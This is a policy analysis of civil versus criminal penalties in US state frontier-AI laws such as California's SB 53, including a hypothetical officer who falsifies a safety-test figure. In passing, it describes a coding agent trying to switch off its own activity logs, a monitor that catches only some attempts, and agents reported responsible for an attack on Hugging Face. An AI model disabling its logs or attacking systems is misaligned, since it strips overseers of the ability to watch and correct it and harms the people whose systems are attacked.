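Companies often lose more from a scandal than from the official penalty. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff and colleagues, 2008) estimated that American companies that regulators had punished for misrepresenting their finances lost 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations as from all the legal penalties combined. If the same ratio held for AI developers, a $1 million fine would cost them more like $8 million, which is still far too small for the example.

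However, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that companies that broke pollution laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so there was little sign of a separate loss of reputation. A likely explanation is that investors stop trusting a company that has lied to them and customers stop buying faulty products, but pollution mostly harms people outside both groups.

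Customers may or may not care that a company skipped a safety test, depending on the risk it was meant to check. Customers who use an AI model to run their business care whether it might damage their systems. They have less reason to care whether it could help a stranger make a virus, since their own risk is no higher than anyone else's. OpenAI's reported revenue rose sharply between mid-August and late September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face had become public. The two revenue reports may not measure the same thing, and OpenAI released a new model in between, but they give no sign that customers left in large numbers.

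Lawsuits can cost more than the state fines. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The settlement is 1,500 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. California's suit against OpenAI could also be expensive, since the state wants the company to give up profits.

But the book settlement was so large because the victims could be identified and copyright law sets damages for each work. If a company skips a test and nobody is hurt, there are no victims to sue it. State fines therefore matter most for risks that are hard to address through lawsuits, such as accidents that are hard to trace or too large for the company to pay for.

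There do not seem to be any empirical studies from 2025 or 2026 of how frontier developers respond to fines. States have fined hardly any of these developers, so researchers have little to study.

### Whether percentage fines are excessive

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that fails to publish a required summary of its training data faces the same maximum fine as one that ignores a serious biological risk. For a company with $70 billion in turnover, that maximum is $2.1 billion. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 also had a single limit for every kind of breach.

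Both laws set a maximum fine but left the amount to someone who could take the seriousness of the breach into account, so the actual fine could be lower. The US Constitution also bans excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful, and the Supreme Court held that taking all of it would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Court confirmed that the ban also applies to the states.

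These safeguards help a company that can afford to argue for years, but they do less for a smaller one deciding whether to settle. The EU's €15 million figure is particularly harsh for small providers, since it would be 30 per cent of annual revenue for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million.

A better design would set lower fines for paperwork violations than for dangerous conduct, as the July 2025 version of SB 53 did with its scale of penalties. Illinois already has one such fine: a developer that fails to file its yearly disclosure statement owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 after a year. Legislators could keep fines of this size for late documents and charge a percentage of revenue to companies that knowingly skip safety tests or lie about the results. The risk of an excessive fine is a reason to scale penalties to the violation, but it does not justify a $1 million limit for the worst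 violations.

### Companies that cannot pay

A fine can deter a company from skipping a precaution even if the company could never pay for the resulting disaster, as Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation implies. A company with $70 billion in revenue could easily pay the $134 million needed in the example.

The basis of the fine matters most for newer companies, which are harder to deter. A start-up might raise $3 billion, spend $1 billion training a model and earn almost nothing. Under SB 53, New York's amended act and SB 315, it would owe none of the main fines because its revenue is below $500 million. The EU could fine it up to €15 million, even though 3 per cent of its turnover would be tiny. SB 1047's formula, which was based on training cost, would have allowed a fine of $100 million. Training cost is a reasonable measure of what such a company can afford, but revenue is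 a better measure for an established company whose latest model cost little compared with its sales. A law could calculate the maximum fine both ways and use the higher figure.

Even a well-designed fine may not deter a company that is running out of money. If it will go bankrupt unless it launches this month, a $100 million fine next year changes little. If the launch fails, its owners will have lost everything by then, and if it succeeds, the company may be able to pay. Collecting the fine after an accident could also leave less money for the victims. Polinsky and Shavell argue that prison can be worth its much higher cost to the state when offenders have too little money for fines to deter them, and a company cannot serve a prison sentence for its officers.

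## Why most bills rely on civil enforcement by attorneys general

State legislators are willing to create AI crimes. In July 2025, MultiState reported that Pennsylvania had created a crime of digital forgery, which covers using a fake likeness of someone to defraud or harm, and that Connecticut and Rhode Island had made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes. Those laws punish people who use AI against others, whereas the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois create no crimes for the companies that build it.

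Legislators have rarely explained this choice in public, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from what they changed, when they changed it and who had asked them to.

### Industry opposition and the governor's signature

Business groups weakened these laws. When SB 53 returned to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in September 2025, the committee's staff listed thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had cut the top penalty, dropped audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and stopped requiring companies to publish their assessments of internal use. None of the changes removed a criminal offense, because the July text did not contain one. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, did not contain one either. Lobbying therefore explains the size of the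 penalties better than it explains why they are civil.

Legislators removed a criminal penalty for perjury from SB 1047, as Anthropic had asked. But criminal liability was only part of what opponents disliked. The coalition letter that R Street published objected to both civil and criminal liability, and many opponents kept fighting the bill after the perjury clause was removed.

Sponsors can also leave out criminal penalties before anyone asks them to. Wiener spent the summer of 2024 denying that his bill would jail developers, and a year later he promoted SB 53 with the words "No liability". He probably wanted to avoid the same fight, though he does not seem to have given that as a reason for omitting criminal penalties.

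There is less evidence that governors insisted on civil penalties. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after legislators had deleted its perjury clause, and he called for severe consequences in his veto message. Hochul cut the fines in New York's bill, which created no crimes. Neither governor seems to have publicly opposed criminal penalties for frontier developers.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted SB 53 to ban only false statements that companies made "intentionally", or at least "intentionally or recklessly". It also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix any violation. The first change would in effect have required a criminal mental state for a civil penalty. The signed law has no grace period, and it exempts a false statement only if it was both honest and reasonable.

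### Vague technical standards

A jury can more easily convict someone of breaking a clear rule, and AI safety has few clear rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of the working group that Newsom set up after his veto, describes current methods for evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc". The report takes no position on any bill, and none of its eight main principles proposes a civil or criminal penalty.

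The June 2024 text of SB 1047 held the original developer responsible for versions of its model that other people had fine-tuned, up to a limit of 3 × 10^25 computing operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) compared this limit with what was known about OpenAI's GPT-4. Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth as many, could start to change a model's behaviour. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that strangers could alter so much. Imprisoning an officer for failing to do so would be hard to defend.

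Legislators also have a constitutional reason to prefer civil penalties. In *Village of Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court observed that courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, because the consequences of misunderstanding a civil law are less severe. SB 53 carried only civil penalties, but Chamber of Progress still complained that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk left too much to the judgment of regulators and whistleblowers.

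This is a good explanation for why legislators did not criminalize taking too few precautions, but it does not explain why they did not criminalize lying, since whether a company ran a particular test is usually a plain question of fact.

### Free-speech limits

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects some lies and struck down a law that made it a crime to claim falsely to have received a military medal. That decision might worry legislators who wanted to imprison executives for false statements on a website. But the leading opinion accepted laws against perjury and against lying to government officials, so a crime limited to lies told to the state would probably be safe.

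Civil penalties are also subject to the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a state cannot use civil libel law to punish speech that it could not punish as a crime. SB 53's ban on false statements may even be easier to challenge than a criminal ban on knowing falsehoods, because it also covers careless mistakes, which the Constitution protects more than deliberate lies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a similar dispute over a law with civil penalties, a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and other controversial content.

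Free speech concerns may have made legislators more cautious, but they are a weak explanation for the choice of civil penalties. The committee's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 does not mention them.

### Attorneys general and consumer law

California often has its attorney general enforce new rules for businesses through civil suits. The state's consumer privacy law works this way, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted when it considered a bill to amend that law. Communications Daily's *Enforcement Comes Into Focus in Calif. Digital Discrimination Bill* (2024) described a bill to ban discrimination in broadband access in which legislators had forgotten to specify who would enforce the ban. The Assembly Judiciary Committee, which later approved SB 53 by 12 votes to 0, filled the gap by letting the attorney general and local public prosecutors sue.

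Habit plausibly explains much of SB 53's penalty clause, but not all of it. California's consumer laws also include crimes, such as the misdemeanour of false advertising, and SB 53, unlike the broadband bill, gives local prosecutors no role in enforcing it.

Legislators who want a single enforcer have a practical reason to avoid creating a crime. California has 58 district attorneys, New York has 62 and Illinois has 102 state's attorneys, and any of them might be able to charge an offence committed in their county. New York's attorney general has no general power to prosecute crimes. A civil law lets a state put one office in charge, and that office can build expertise in a very technical subject. Companies also like having only one office to deal with and one interpretation of the law to follow.

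Attorneys general have won very large civil settlements. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, 52 state and territory attorneys general signed one in 1998 with the four largest American tobacco companies, which had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The companies had known for decades that smoking was dangerous, but litigation brought the evidence out only after a great many people had died. The working group cited this delay to argue for early transparency.

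### Private lawsuits

The laws leave out private lawsuits as well as criminal penalties, and there is better evidence that companies care about the lawsuits. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a bill that would ban two rat poisons and let private individuals sue. CalChamber (2024) reported that it dropped its opposition once legislators removed the right to sue, although the ban remained. The governor signed the bill.

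Illinois companies have particular reason to worry about private lawsuits. The state's biometric privacy law lets people sue over the misuse of their fingerprints and face scans, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one class action under it. Illinois legislators excluded private lawsuits from SB 315, as New York legislators had done with the RAISE Act.

Resistance to private lawsuits explains why the attorney general enforces these laws, but not why the penalties are civil, since a state can create a crime without letting private parties sue. That resistance may still have affected the bargaining, because a sponsor who has given up private lawsuits needs the attorney general to have effective powers, and one who also gives up criminal penalties has only the attorney general's civil suits left.

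### Copied text and federal preemption

Some of the similarity between the laws comes from copying. Hochul took most of her rewrite from SB 53, and Illinois legislators borrowed from both California and New York. The three laws are therefore weaker evidence than three independent decisions would be. If California had kept a criminal penalty, the other two states might have copied it.

Copying from other bills can also introduce errors. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the RAISE Act's audit requirement as a reason to add audits to SB 53. New York legislators had already deleted that requirement before passing the act, and the committee seems to have read an earlier version.

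The prospect of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, gave states another reason to keep their laws similar and modest. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on enforcing most state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to MultiState. The working group published its report while Congress was still debating such limits, according to Industry Insider's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits*. The group recommended that states align their standards to reduce the burden on developers, but it also warned that weak federal tobacco rules had once overridden stronger state ones.

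SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules. It also bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

The threat of preemption probably encouraged states to write narrower laws, but it explains little about why they chose civil penalties. The version of the moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 exempted state provisions that carried criminal penalties, so a state that wanted to protect its AI law would have had a reason to add them. The Senate had already removed the moratorium by the time Wiener expanded SB 53 in July.

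### Whether civil fines are enough

Supporters of criminal penalties argue that a fine on the company barely affects the officer who lied, but she would have to serve a prison sentence herself. Even a small chance of prison might worry a wealthy executive more than a fine her employer pays.

They can also argue that knowing lies about mass-casualty risks deserve punishment whether or not the punishment deters anyone. In California, a parent who hides a part-time job to keep her welfare benefits could face up to four years in custody for perjury, while an executive who publishes an invented result from a bioweapons test faces no personal penalty under SB 53. It is hard to justify treating the parent more harshly.

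Their third argument is that criminal enforcement makes investigation easier. Police can search an office without warning, while a company that receives a subpoena knows what the state is looking for. Prosecutors can also offer a junior employee leniency in return for evidence against her boss. But California judges can mostly issue search warrants only in felony cases, so the advantage of surprise searches depends on whether the crime is a felony. The attorney general can also already demand documents and testimony before suing.

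Opponents of criminal penalties reply that criminal cases are much harder to prove, so prosecutors would rarely bring them. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on punishment and concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people more than a harsher sentence does. Most of that research concerns ordinary crime, and executives may react differently. But the findings suggest that a state with a limited budget should fund auditors before prosecutions.

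Criminal penalties could also make companies less safe if staff stopped writing things down. An engineer who thinks a prosecutor might read her messages could raise her doubts about a test by phone instead, leaving her colleagues no record to learn from. To address a similar problem in aviation, the United States has since 1976 let pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who do so, except for crimes and deliberate violations. Legislators could similarly protect AI staff who report honest mistakes in testing, but not those who lie.

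Finally, existing crimes, such as the state and federal offences for false filings, already cover many lies. Prosecuting somebody also does not fix the problem that made the lie dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues describe the case of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program spread to 5 to 10 per cent of the computers on the internet in a day in 1988. A court convicted him of computer crime and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine, but the weaknesses his program had exploited remained.

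### One officer and a false test result

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to release a new coding agent only if its monitoring software catches at least 95 per cent of the agent's attempts to switch off its own activity logs. In testing, the software catches 284 of 400 attempts, or 71 per cent. The vice-president for safety knows this, but reports 96 per cent in the transparency report on the company's website and in a confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The company releases the agent and nobody is hurt.

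Under SB 53, the attorney general could sue over the two false statements and the breach of the framework. If a court counted these as three violations, the company could owe up to $3 million. The vice-president would owe nothing, and she might own shares worth far more than the company's penalty if the launch went well.

She might currently face a felony charge under section 115 of the Penal Code for the summary, but probably only a misdemeanour charge for the website report. A new crime of knowingly making a false statement in any document that SB 53 requires would cover both. It would add most for published reports, where existing offences are weakest.

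Whether prosecutors could convict her would depend on how she learned the true figure.

| What the evidence shows | Civil case against the company | Criminal case against her |
|---|---|---|
| The testers emailed her the real figure and she replied "Use 96" | Strong | Strong |
| A tester told her the real figure by phone, and she denies it | Strong | Weak, unless other evidence supports the tester |
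| Her deputy changed the figure, and she approved the report without checking | Strong, since nobody at the company could call the deputy's figure reasonable | Probably fails against her, but strong against the deputy |

The civil case is strong in every row because the attorney general does not have to prove what she knew. The criminal case is more useful in the third row than it first appears, because if the deputy had changed the figure on her instructions, prosecutors could offer him a deal for testifying against her.

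A possible criminal charge can also make the civil case harder. A witness who could be charged may refuse to testify because her answers might incriminate her, and a civil jury in California, unlike one in federal court, may not hold that silence against her. But section 115 already gives her a reason to stay silent about the summary, so a new crime would make only a modest difference.

Neither civil nor criminal penalties matter if nobody compares the figure a developer publishes with its test records, and SB 53 does not require an outsider to make that comparison.

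The next vice-president might ask her staff to give her test results only by phone. A legislature could prevent this fairly easily by requiring companies to keep the original results for several years and to name the person who approved each published figure, so that a missing record would itself be a violation.

In this example, the argument for a narrow crime is stronger than the argument against it. The lie concerns a number that is easy to check, and an honest officer has nothing to fear from a law that requires proof of knowledge. But these laws have largely ignored a middle option, civil penalties for individuals. The Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a court to bar a person who has committed securities fraud from running a public company, and its settlements usually forbid defendants to let an employer or insurer pay their fines. A state could do the same to the vice-president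 without proving her guilt beyond reasonable doubt. She would lose her career and some of her own money but would not go to prison.

### How far the pattern holds

The pattern of civil enforcement by attorneys general comes from three state laws that copied from one another, and legislators wrote all three before the attack on Hugging Face became public. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI reported that its agents were responsible for the attack. Several of the federal bills that followed would send people to prison for defying an order to halt a model, failing to contain AI agents or building superintelligence.

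Some of the reasons state laws rely on civil enforcement do not apply to Congress. The Department of Justice brings both civil and criminal cases for the federal government, so a federal crime would not be enforced by dozens of county prosecutors. Members of Congress also do not need to worry about preemption, because Congress has the power to preempt state laws.

Comparing laws that have passed with bills that have not is misleading. SB 1047 contained a perjury clause for more than six months, and the clause was removed less than two weeks before the legislature passed the bill. Someone surveying frontier AI bills in July 2024 could have concluded that California favoured criminal penalties. The sponsors of the federal bills have not yet had to bargain for votes or for the president's signature, so their criminal clauses may not survive either.

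The FRONTIER Act is also closer to the state laws than its ten-year prison term suggests, because it reserves prison for people who wilfully defy an emergency order. Such an order is specific, so the objection about vague standards is much weaker. If Congress passes that clause unchanged, that will suggest legislators were mainly reluctant to criminalise uncertain safety judgments. If the clause is dropped during negotiations, as SB 1047's was, industry pressure will look like the better explanation.
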